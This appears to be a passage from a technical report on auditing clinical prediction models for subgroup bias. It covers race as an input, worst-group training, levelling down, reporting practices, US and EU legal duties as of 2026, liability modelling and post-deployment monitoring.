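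However, recalibration also widened the differences in error rates between groups, and it didn't help every group at the higher threshold. For Black men with a predicted risk of 20%, an overestimate of about three percentage points became an underestimate of about seven. The recalibration sample had only about 2,600 people across all four groups, so this could easily be due to chance. The study examined a calculator that predates the PREVENT equations, but its main result should apply wherever a guideline sets a fixed threshold that suits every group.

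### Race as a model input

Developers disagree most about whether to include race in a model. Including it lets the model predict different risks for patients whose records are otherwise identical, which can correct for real differences in the data.

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) tested whether adding race improved predictions of ten-year colorectal cancer risk in 77,836 adults in the southern United States. A reported family history of the disease raised the odds of cancer by 74% in White participants but made no difference in Black participants, who were also more likely not to know their family history. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk. Adding race, and letting the effect of family history vary with it, improved calibration for both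 groups.

Zink and colleagues attribute much of this to family history that Black participants did not report. Underreporting probably explains only a small part of it. Suppose that family history truly raises everyone's odds by 74%, and that half of the Black participants who had a family history did not report it. Most of the people recorded as having no family history would still have none, so the apparent increase would fall only to about 66%. Adding the race term improved the predictions but did not show why they had been wrong.

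The cohort was also unusual because 69% of it was Black. A typical dataset would include far fewer Black patients from whom to estimate how the effect of family history differs.

The best-known argument against using race comes from kidney medicine. A standard formula for kidney function raised Black patients' results by about 16%, on the theory that they had more muscle and therefore more creatinine. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, this made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants.

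A race term can entrench a social category in clinical care even when it improves predictions. Each patient's prediction depends partly on a group average, and the effects of poverty or discrimination can be mistaken for biology. Patients of mixed ancestry have to be assigned to one of the formula's categories. If a group's circumstances improve, the formula will still classify its members as high-risk until someone refits it.

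Removing race can also do harm. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) cites research in which a kidney formula without race underestimated Black patients' kidney function relative to White patients'. Khor, Haupt and colleagues, who wrote the paper, followed 4,230 Californians after colorectal cancer surgery and compared several models for predicting recurrence. The table shows the share of recurrences that three of the models missed at a 5% risk threshold.

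| Model | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race left out | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Race included | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| Separate model for each group | 8.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 9.5% |

Including race reduced missed recurrences in every minority group, partly because the model flagged more patients in those groups. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may harm minority patients. But including race raised net benefit for Hispanic patients and for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, and lowered it for Black and White patients. The changes were at most 2.3 percentage points of the maximum possible benefit, and some or all may be due to chance.

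A developer should build the model both with and without race and compare the two versions' calibration and net benefit in each group, because this evidence doesn't support always including race or always removing it. If including race improves decisions for the minority, it can temporarily substitute for missing information, such as a reliable family history, while the developer tries to collect that information. A model that includes race can still serve a minority worse, as the genotype-guided warfarin algorithm did for Black patients.

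### Separate and specialised models

A separate model for each group can learn that a symptom means different things in different patients. This worked for the GRACE score, which had many thousands of records from women. But each model learns only from its own group, so a small group's model may predict worse than a shared one. In Khor and colleagues' study, separate models lowered the AUC in every group, including from 0.76 to 0.75 for White patients and from 0.72 to 0.68 for Hispanic patients. The model for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients had data from 490 people, only about 60 of whom had a recurrence within three years.

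A compromise is to train on everyone but give one group more influence. Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* to predict deaths in intensive care and survival after breast or lung cancer. For example, to build a model for Asian patients with breast cancer, they kept all the training records and added copies of the records of Asian patients who had died within five years. They trained 20 versions with different numbers of copies, then chose one partly by how well it performed for Asian patients.

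The original breast cancer model identified 62% of deaths among Asian patients, and the specialised one identified 78%. For patients in their forties, the figure rose from 58% to 75%. The models specialised for Black and Hispanic patients did worse than the original for Asian patients, identifying 55% and 58% of deaths respectively.

The method did not always work. In intensive care, the model specialised for Black patients correctly predicted more of the deaths among Hispanic and Asian patients than the models specialised for those groups. For breast cancer patients aged 90 or over, the original model was slightly better at predicting deaths than the specialised one.

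A rise in sensitivity also doesn't show that a model has learned more about a group. Copying the records of patients who died adds no new information, but it raises the group's death rate in the training data above the true rate, so the model flags more of the group's members, much as it would with a lower threshold. For one group, patients under 30, the extra false alarms outweighed the gain in sensitivity. Afrose and colleagues also state that their method can't correct for underdiagnosis or faulty measurement.

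### Changing the threshold or withholding the model

If a model estimates minority patients' risk at half its true value, using a 5% treatment threshold for them selects the same patients as recalibrating the model and keeping the usual 10% threshold. Changing the threshold is a quick fix, but the predicted risk will still mislead any doctor who reads it. A separate threshold also makes sense if treatment helps the group more or harms it less. But if the predicted risks are correct and treatment works equally well in every group, lowering one group's threshold means treating people for whom the harms exceed the benefits.

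Thresholds are also hard to set for small groups. Afrose and colleagues chose the best threshold for each group without changing the model. This made little difference in large groups but made predictions worse in small ones, such as intensive care patients under 30. A threshold that happens to suit a few patients in one sample may not suit others. For medical images, *OxEnsemble* (2025) notes that using group thresholds also requires the software to know the patient's group, which isn't part of the image.

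Sometimes the best option is not to use the model. In a policy brief, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah say this may be appropriate when a model does not promote health equity. A hospital can also withhold the model from one group only. The warfarin guideline, for example, advises ignoring incomplete genetic results for patients with African ancestry.

Withholding a model from a subgroup means deciding what those patients get instead. In the colorectal study, treating every Hispanic patient as high-risk achieved 67.5% of the maximum possible net benefit, more than any of the models. For White patients, the same policy achieved 50.5%, while every model achieved at least 60%. The policy's advantage over the models for Hispanic patients was small and could be chance, but the result shows that a simple rule can perform about as well as a model.

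If ordinary care is worse than the flawed model, withholding the model from a subgroup harms the patients this was meant to protect. Withholding it can also become permanent, because the hospital stops learning how the model performs for those patients. One solution is to keep calculating their scores without showing the scores to doctors.

### Average error or the worst group's error

Some developers think the fault lies in the training goal itself. Ordinary training looks for the model settings θ that minimise the average error over all N patients:

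minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ ℓ(y_i, f_θ(x_i)).

Here x_i is patient i's data, y_i is the label, f_θ(x_i) is the prediction, and ℓ measures how wrong it is. Worst-group training instead minimises the error of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/N_g) Σ ℓ(y_i, f_θ(x_i)), summing over the N_g patients in group g.

In practice, the training algorithm repeatedly gives more weight to the groups with the highest error.

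The two goals lead to different choices between the invented treatments in the first section. A developer who must choose one treatment for everyone would pick A to get the best average result, but B to get the best result for the worst-off group, because B's success rate in the group where it works less well is 50%, compared with 40% for A.

Minimizing average error can be justified because it counts every patient equally and benefits the most people. But a group's care arguably shouldn't depend on its size, and the patients whom the model serves worst arguably have the strongest claim to improvement, which favors minimizing error in the group where it is highest. However, that group is not always the one the model serves worst. In Stanford hospital data, differences in error between groups mostly reflected how common the outcome was. About 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital,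 compared with 4% of those aged 75 to 89. Worst-group training could therefore concentrate on the oldest patients even if the model already predicted their deaths as well as possible.

Those data come from *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the largest comparison of the two goals in this report. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues used three databases, the biggest with 212,140 patients, to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions. They compared ordinary training on all patients with several forms of worst-group training, separate models for each group, and sampling each group equally. With few exceptions, no alternative beat ordinary training, even for the worst-off group. In one exception, equal sampling roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients in the Stanford model of hospital deaths.

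Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving a model for a group may require more data from that group or better predictors. Their datasets were large, and they caution that the alternatives might do better with small datasets or extreme imbalance. They also had too few patients in some groups to rule out modest improvements.

The dispute matters less if the model can treat groups differently, because giving each group the treatment that works better for it is the best choice under either goal. Developers should look for such a solution before deciding whose errors matter more.

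### Equality by making the model worse

Even with separate treatments, success rates in the invented example are 70% for the majority and 60% for the minority. Suppose a regulator demands equal rates and no better treatment exists for the minority. The hospital could comply by giving half of the 900 majority patients treatment B, which works less well for them. The majority's success rate would fall to 60%, so 90 fewer patients would be treated successfully and no one would benefit.

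*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down and explains that it can happen unintentionally. A rule that requires equal sensitivity doesn't specify what the sensitivity should be, so the software selects the equal value that reduces accuracy least. That usually means changing borderline predictions in both groups. In cancer screening, the software would flag more borderline patients in the group with low sensitivity, which helps them, but it would also stop flagging some in the other group, which helps no one.

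They found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The examples used income and credit data, so they show how the software behaves but not how often levelling down occurs in medicine.

A hospital that looks only at the gap between groups could easily think the problem is nearly solved and miss that one group's cases are being missed more often. In the colorectal study, using separate models shrank the gap in missed recurrences between the best and worst groups from 8.9 percentage points to 1.2. The share missed fell from 12.0% to 8.3% for Hispanic patients, but it stayed at 8.3% for Black patients and rose from 3.1% to 8.4% for White patients. White patients also had fewer false alarms, so the change was not purely a loss for them.

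Equalising treatment rates can be even worse than equalising error rates. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example in which treatment helps patients who avoid side effects as much as it harms those who don't. Treatment is therefore worthwhile only for patients whose chance of side effects is below 50%. If a smaller share of minority patients than majority patients meets that condition, equalising treatment rates means treating minority patients who will probably be harmed, or withholding treatment from majority patients who would probably benefit.

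Mittelstadt and colleagues still consider equality measures useful for finding problems, but they propose correcting those problems with minimum rates, such as a sensitivity of at least 75% in every group. *OxEnsemble* also favours a minimum in medicine, and points out that a model that gives everyone the same answer can satisfy some equality measures. A minimum for sensitivity alone has a similar weakness, because a model can meet it by flagging everyone, so it also needs a limit on false alarms or a check of net benefit.

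### When a correction costs the majority something

Giving a Black patient a more accurate warfarin dose does not make a White patient's care worse. The same is true of most dosing rules and of drugs in good supply. In these cases, if a hospital can correct the model for one group without changing it for others, the only reason not to is the work involved.

When a programme's capacity is fixed, correcting a model can prevent more events overall but take places from majority patients. Suppose a follow-up programme has 100 places and prevents half of the events its patients would otherwise have. After the hospital corrects a model that underestimated minority patients' risk, ten places go to minority patients with a 30% risk instead of majority patients with a 20% risk. On average, the programme prevents 1.5 events among the ten new patients, compared with one among the ten they replaced.

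Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the Black share rose from 66.1% to 74.4% when Zink and colleagues included race in a colorectal cancer model. If a clinic screened that half, about eight in every 100 places would move from White to Black participants. This shift seems justified, because the model without race had underestimated Black participants' risk.

The trade-off becomes harder if the hospital goes beyond correcting errors. If it moved another ten places from majority patients with a 25% risk to minority patients with a 15% risk, the programme would prevent 0.5 fewer events in total. Some people would accept that loss to make up for past neglect. This is a value judgement, which the hospital should make openly rather than leave to a setting in the training software.

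### Recent attempts to close gaps without losing accuracy

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 aim to narrow diagnostic gaps between groups without reducing a model's overall accuracy. *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (Zhang, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most detailed tests. Its method measures how far the model's score for the correct diagnosis exceeds its score for the highest-scoring wrong one. Training penalises differences between groups in the distribution of these margins, and the finished model doesn't need to know a patient's group.

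For skin cancer, the AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.97, and the largest gap in sensitivity between groups defined by age and sex fell from 50 percentage points to 26. For glaucoma, the AUC was 0.72 compared with 0.71, and the gap fell from 41 points to 31. But the paper's counts of the cases the model missed in each group imply different gaps.

| Condition | Reported gap in sensitivity (points) | Gap implied by the counts (points) | Cases missed before | Cases missed after |
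|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 50 → 26 | 28 → 20 | 64 of 379 | 46 of 379 |
| Glaucoma | 41 → 31 | 30 → 32 | 549 of 721 | 521 of 721 |

The two sets of figures may come from different training runs. The counts show no narrowing of the gap for glaucoma. Missed cases fell in every group for both conditions, so the method doesn't seem to have made the better-served groups worse off. But the corrected glaucoma model still missed 72% of cases, including 34 of 37 among White women aged 60 or under. Some groups were also very small. Only eight men aged 40 or under had skin cancer, so each missed case lowered that group's sensitivity by 12.5 points.

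Zhang and colleagues also tested older remedies on the skin images. Worst-group training lowered the AUC to 0.92 and left a gap of 46 points, consistent with the disappointing results from 2021. Simply giving some groups' images more weight did nearly as well as the new method, with an AUC of 0.97 and a gap of 28 points, so developers should try that first.

*Equitable artificial intelligence for glaucoma screening with fair identity normalization* (2025) reports a method that evens out the importance of image features across groups. It raised the overall AUC from 0.82 to 0.85 and the AUC for Black patients from 0.77 to 0.82. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) presents a training penalty aimed at the groups with the worst rates of missed diagnoses and false alarms, and reports that it preserves diagnostic performance. These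 results weaken the argument that making a model fairer must make it less accurate. But both studies concern diagnosis from images, and neither shows that patients received better treatment.

### Auditing the corrected model on fresh patients

A corrected model usually looks better than it is on the data used to correct it. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and tests each on the 30 heart attacks in the interpreter group. If every version has a true sensitivity of 60%, and their errors are independent, the best one will appear to find about 76% of the heart attacks. The developer would report a 16-point improvement that doesn't exist. Real versions make many of the same errors, so the false improvement would be smaller, but not zero.

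Researchers often don't use held-out data to determine error rates. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite an analysis of fairness methods for images in which none of the methods had done so.

The fresh patients should also include some from the hospital that will use the model. Lab Manager describes an MIT study in which researchers retrained medical imaging models to make them fairer. The corrections worked best when the researchers tested the models on the same types of patients as in the training data. On about 12,000 images from another collection, Zhang and colleagues' corrected skin cancer model had a sensitivity gap of 15 points, compared with 23 for the uncorrected model. But its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.76, about the same as the uncorrected model's.

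The new audit has to cover every group on the original list, because a correction for one group can harm another. It should also repeat the original measures, including calibration and net benefit. If a group has too few patients for a separate test set, the developer can use cross-validation, as Khor and colleagues did. They split their patients into five parts and predicted each part's outcomes with a model trained on the other four. This uses every patient for testing, but it can't show whether the correction will work at another hospital.

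## Reporting the audit and monitoring the model in use

A hospital that adopts a model often has to rely on someone else's audit. The audit report should let readers check the conclusion and repeat the comparison on their own patients. The table shows what the report needs to contain, with example entries for the invented heart attack model and its interpreter group.

| Item | Example entry | Why readers need it |
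|---|---|---|
| Subgroup definition and size | Record states that an interpreter is needed: 600 patients, 30 heart attacks. All others: 9,400 patients, 752 heart attacks | They can define the same group and see how little 30 events can show |
| Source of the labels | Diagnosis recorded within 30 days. In the interpreter group, 45% had no second troponin test | Untested patients may be recorded as healthy |
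| Threshold | Predicted risk of 5% or more | Sensitivity depends on it |
| Estimates with 95% intervals | Sensitivity 73% (56–86%) against 85% (82–87%). Gap of 12 points (−1 to 30) | The percentages alone look conclusive |
| Comparisons planned and made | Six groups planned, 20 examined | Some gaps among 20 groups will be chance |
| Untested groups | Deaf patients: four heart attacks, no estimate | Otherwise they may assume the model works for this group |
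| Decision | Use the model, but give everyone in the interpreter group a second troponin test. Repeat the audit after 50 more heart attacks | They can judge whether the evidence justified it |

The interval for the gap includes both zero and ten points, so by the rule given earlier there are too few patients to tell. A full report would also give the version of the model tested and each group's specificity, calibration and net benefit.

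### What developers disclose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices and publishes summaries of the evidence for them. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes a review of 692 AI devices that the agency approved between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity, and 0.9% reported anything about socioeconomic status. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher but still low figure of 15.5% for race or ethnicity among devices authorised in 2024. Manufacturers may have run tests that the summaries omit, but hospitals can't use those results unless they have access to them.

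Reporting who was in a study is also much less informative than reporting how well the model worked for them. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) counted how many of 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products reported each.

| What the study reported | Studies (of 545) |
|---|---|
| Number of patients by sex, age group or race/ethnicity | 392 (72%) |
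| Number of patients and results for at least one of these | 77 (14%) |
| Number of patients by race or ethnicity | 45 (8%) |
| Number of patients and results by race or ethnicity | 8 (1.5%) |

The 77 studies covered 52 products, which leaves about 200 products with no such results for any group. More recent studies were not significantly more likely to report subgroup results, and manufacturer funding made no significant difference. The review covers only radiology papers found by November 2024, and one person selected them, but small errors in selection wouldn't change the overall findings.

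Without subgroup results, readers can only calculate the worst case:

lowest possible sensitivity in a group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ group's share of patients with the disease.

Walston and colleagues apply this to a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%. If women make up 47% of patients, its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14%, it could be zero. They calculate these minimums from each group's share of all patients, which is correct only if the disease is equally common in every group.

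Ophthalmology studies report patients' race or ethnicity more often than radiology studies do, but their reporting has not improved either. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 46% of studies reported race, ethnicity or ancestry in 2020 and 35% in 2023. Evidence of how AI devices affect patients' health is even rarer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted only three devices that had been tested on outcomes such as death or readmission.

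Bissoto and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, stresses detailed subgroup analysis, and that FUTURE-AI and PROBAST+AI stress systematic checks for bias. Walston and colleagues recommend following such standards and presenting subgroup results in a short, uniform "facts label".

### Legal duties at the end of 2026

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule published in May 2024 applies this prohibition to clinical models. Its section 92.210, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, bars hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating through such tools. The tools need not be automated, as McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support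 tools* explains, so the section covers a printed risk score as well as a neural network.

Section 92.210 also creates an "ongoing duty" to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination each one poses. Many clinical models use age or sex, so this search should find them. McDermott notes that the regulator does not specify how often organisations must assess a tool.

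The law is less clear about tools that use none of these traits but are less accurate for one group. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) calls the question unsettled. Income and housing are not protected traits under the rule, although they affected language models' advice in the Mount Sinai study.

In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. The other provisions, including Section 92.210, remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). But Luan and colleagues note that an executive order directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group without openly treating it differently. Most of the gaps a subgroup audit finds would be cases of disparate impact.

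Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about the tools they buy. Since January 2025, federally certified health record software has had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include the intended population, the training data, known risks and measured performance. ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, advised clinicians in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) that this information could help them comply with the nondiscrimination rule.

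In October 2026 the same office finalised a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, which eliminates these "model cards", according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, except for some amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027.

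Hospitals will therefore still have to look for discrimination, but software developers will no longer have to supply facts that would help them find it. Hospitals can still demand those facts in their contracts. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) offers sample clauses and a checklist to use before buying.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats many AI medical devices as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. It also lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups. Article 26 requires the organisations that use a system to monitor it, and Article 72 requires its developer to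 do so too. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The adopted text set their start date at August 2, 2027, and the European Commission later proposed postponing it.

### How liability could change the design and use of models

Luan and colleagues built an economic model of what happens when doctors can be held liable for using an unequal algorithm. A firm earns a fee each time a doctor consults its tool. It chooses the tool's accuracy, ρ, separately for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, and pays κ × (ρ − ½)² in development costs for each group. The cost factor κ is higher for the disadvantaged group because its data are scarcer. Doctors consult the tool when they are unsure which of two treatments is right. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation for a disadvantaged patient faces an expected legal cost if the tool is less accurate for that group, but not if it is equally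 accurate for both.

The next table uses invented values in the paper's equations. The groups are the same size, and the benefit of the right treatment is 1. The fee is 0.15, the cost factors are 0.4 and 1, and each use costs the doctor a net 0.02.

| Expected legal cost of an error | Accuracy, advantaged | Accuracy, disadvantaged | Cases in which doctors use the tool, advantaged | Cases in which doctors use the tool, disadvantaged |
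|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 65% | 71% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 88% | 67% | 71% | 22% |
| 0.15 or more | 71% | 71% | 39% | 39% |

A small liability makes the firm improve the tool slightly for disadvantaged patients, but doctors still consult it less often for them. When the liability exceeds about 0.14, the firm earns more from a tool that is equally accurate for both groups. The firm equalizes accuracy mainly by lowering it for the advantaged group, because raising it for the disadvantaged group is expensive.

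With other values, doctors' use of the tool for disadvantaged patients starts to recover before the firm switches. In the equations, this turning point occurs at 75% accuracy for that group, although the exact figure depends on the assumed cost formula.

In this model, requiring equal accuracy by law can leave both groups worse off when liability is low and the firm's fee is in a middle range. The advantaged group loses accuracy, while doctors who profit from each use consult the tool for disadvantaged patients who gain too little to justify its cost. The disadvantaged group benefits from the requirement if the fee is higher, or if doctors lose more in reputation by using the tool than they earn from it.

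These predictions come from theory, not from data on how doctors or firms have responded to the 2024 rule. The model also assumes that doctors know the tool's accuracy in each group, but hardly any of the studies that Walston and colleagues reviewed reported accuracy by race. If doctors don't know the accuracy, firms have less reason to improve it. Still, the predicted avoidance is plausible, and a hospital can check for it by counting how often staff consult a tool for patients in each group.

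### What to track after release

An audit describes a model at one point in time, but patients, tests and treatments change. Some subgroup figures are available immediately, while others require outcomes, which accumulate slowly in a small group. A hospital could use a schedule like this one, adjusting the limits to the harm an error would cause.

| Figure for each group | When to check | What should trigger a review |
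|---|---|---|
| Patients scored, and scores with missing inputs | Monthly | Missing inputs rise in one group only |
| Patients flagged | Monthly | The rate changes without a known change in patients |
| Use of the tool, and advice rejected | Quarterly | Staff begin to treat its advice differently in one group |
| Observed and expected events | After every 20 expected events | 30 or more events |
| Sensitivity, false alarms and net benefit | After every 50 events | The gap exceeds the limit set in the audit |

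If a model correctly predicts an average of 20 events, a limit of 30 will produce a false alarm about 2% of the time. But if the true average is 30, so that the model underestimates risk by a third, the check will detect this only about half the time. A hospital should therefore also keep a running total. Checking more often increases the chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level would produce at least one in 46% of years.

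Some events should trigger a review even without statistical evidence of a problem. These include a new version of the model, a new scanner or laboratory test, a change in how staff record diagnoses, and serious harm to a patient after wrong advice from the model. For a language model, the hospital should repeat the swap tests whenever the supplier updates it. The hospital should also decide in advance who will conduct each review and who can suspend the model.

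Monitoring can also reveal groups missing from the original list. Bissoto and colleagues propose clustering to find them. One cluster in their X-ray study was associated with needing an interpreter and with support devices such as tubes. In that cluster, the model detected 37% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. The devices may explain the difference, so the next step would be to compare patients with similar devices who do and don't need an interpreter.

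### When the model's advice changes the labels

Once staff act on a model's advice, the advice affects the records used to judge the model. Suppose 100 patients in each group have a disease, and the model flags 80 in the majority and 60 in the minority. Staff test everyone the model flags but only a tenth of the sick patients it misses. The test is always right, and untested patients are recorded as healthy.

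| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged and tested | 80 | 60 |
| Sick patients not flagged but tested anyway | 2 | 4 |
| Sick patients never tested | 18 | 36 |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Measured sensitivity | 98% | 94% |

A 20-point gap now looks like a four-point gap, and both groups' results look excellent. If the developer retrains the model on these records, the model will learn from data that wrongly label most of the patients it missed as healthy.

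Treatment can also hide a model's errors. Suppose the model predicts a 20% risk for a group of minority patients whose risk without treatment is 30%. If being flagged by the model leads to treatment that prevents a third of events, 20% of the group will have the event, and the model will look perfectly calibrated for them.

The hospital can limit the first problem by testing a random sample of unflagged patients in each group, where this is safe and acceptable to them. If each group in the table had 800 unflagged patients, testing 200 from each would find about five sick majority patients and ten sick minority patients. These numbers are too small to measure the gap well, but they would show that the model misses far more sick patients than the records suggest. For the treatment problem, the hospital should record each score, whether staff saw it, and what they did next. It can then compare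 similar patients who did and did not get treatment, although this comparison has the same weaknesses as any other estimate from records. Where doctors don't yet rely on the model, the hospital can avoid both problems by calculating scores without displaying them.

### Overrides by group

An override occurs when a clinician rejects the model's advice. Staff may override a model more often for minority patients because they notice that its advice is worse for those patients. They may also be dismissing good advice or worrying about liability.

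Patients' outcomes can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose staff reject 20% of alerts for majority patients and 40% for minority patients. If 5% of the patients with rejected alerts in each group turn out to be ill, the model is probably raising more false alarms for minority patients, and staff are recognising them. If the figure is 5% for majority patients but 15% for minority patients, staff are more often ignoring correct alerts for minority patients. The hospital must follow up both groups equally, because patients whose alerts were rejected may not get the test that would reveal the illness.

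If clinicians recorded a short reason with each override, the pattern would be easier to interpret. For example, if they often write that an interpreter later obtained a different history, the problem is probably in the model's inputs. Staff also override a model when they treat someone it didn't flag, and the hospital should count these cases separately because they may be patients the model missed.

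Equal override rates across patient groups don't show that a model works equally well for each group. Doctors did little to correct the cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, even though it badly underestimated Black patients' needs. If staff rarely question a model's advice, their overrides will reveal little about its mistakes in any group.
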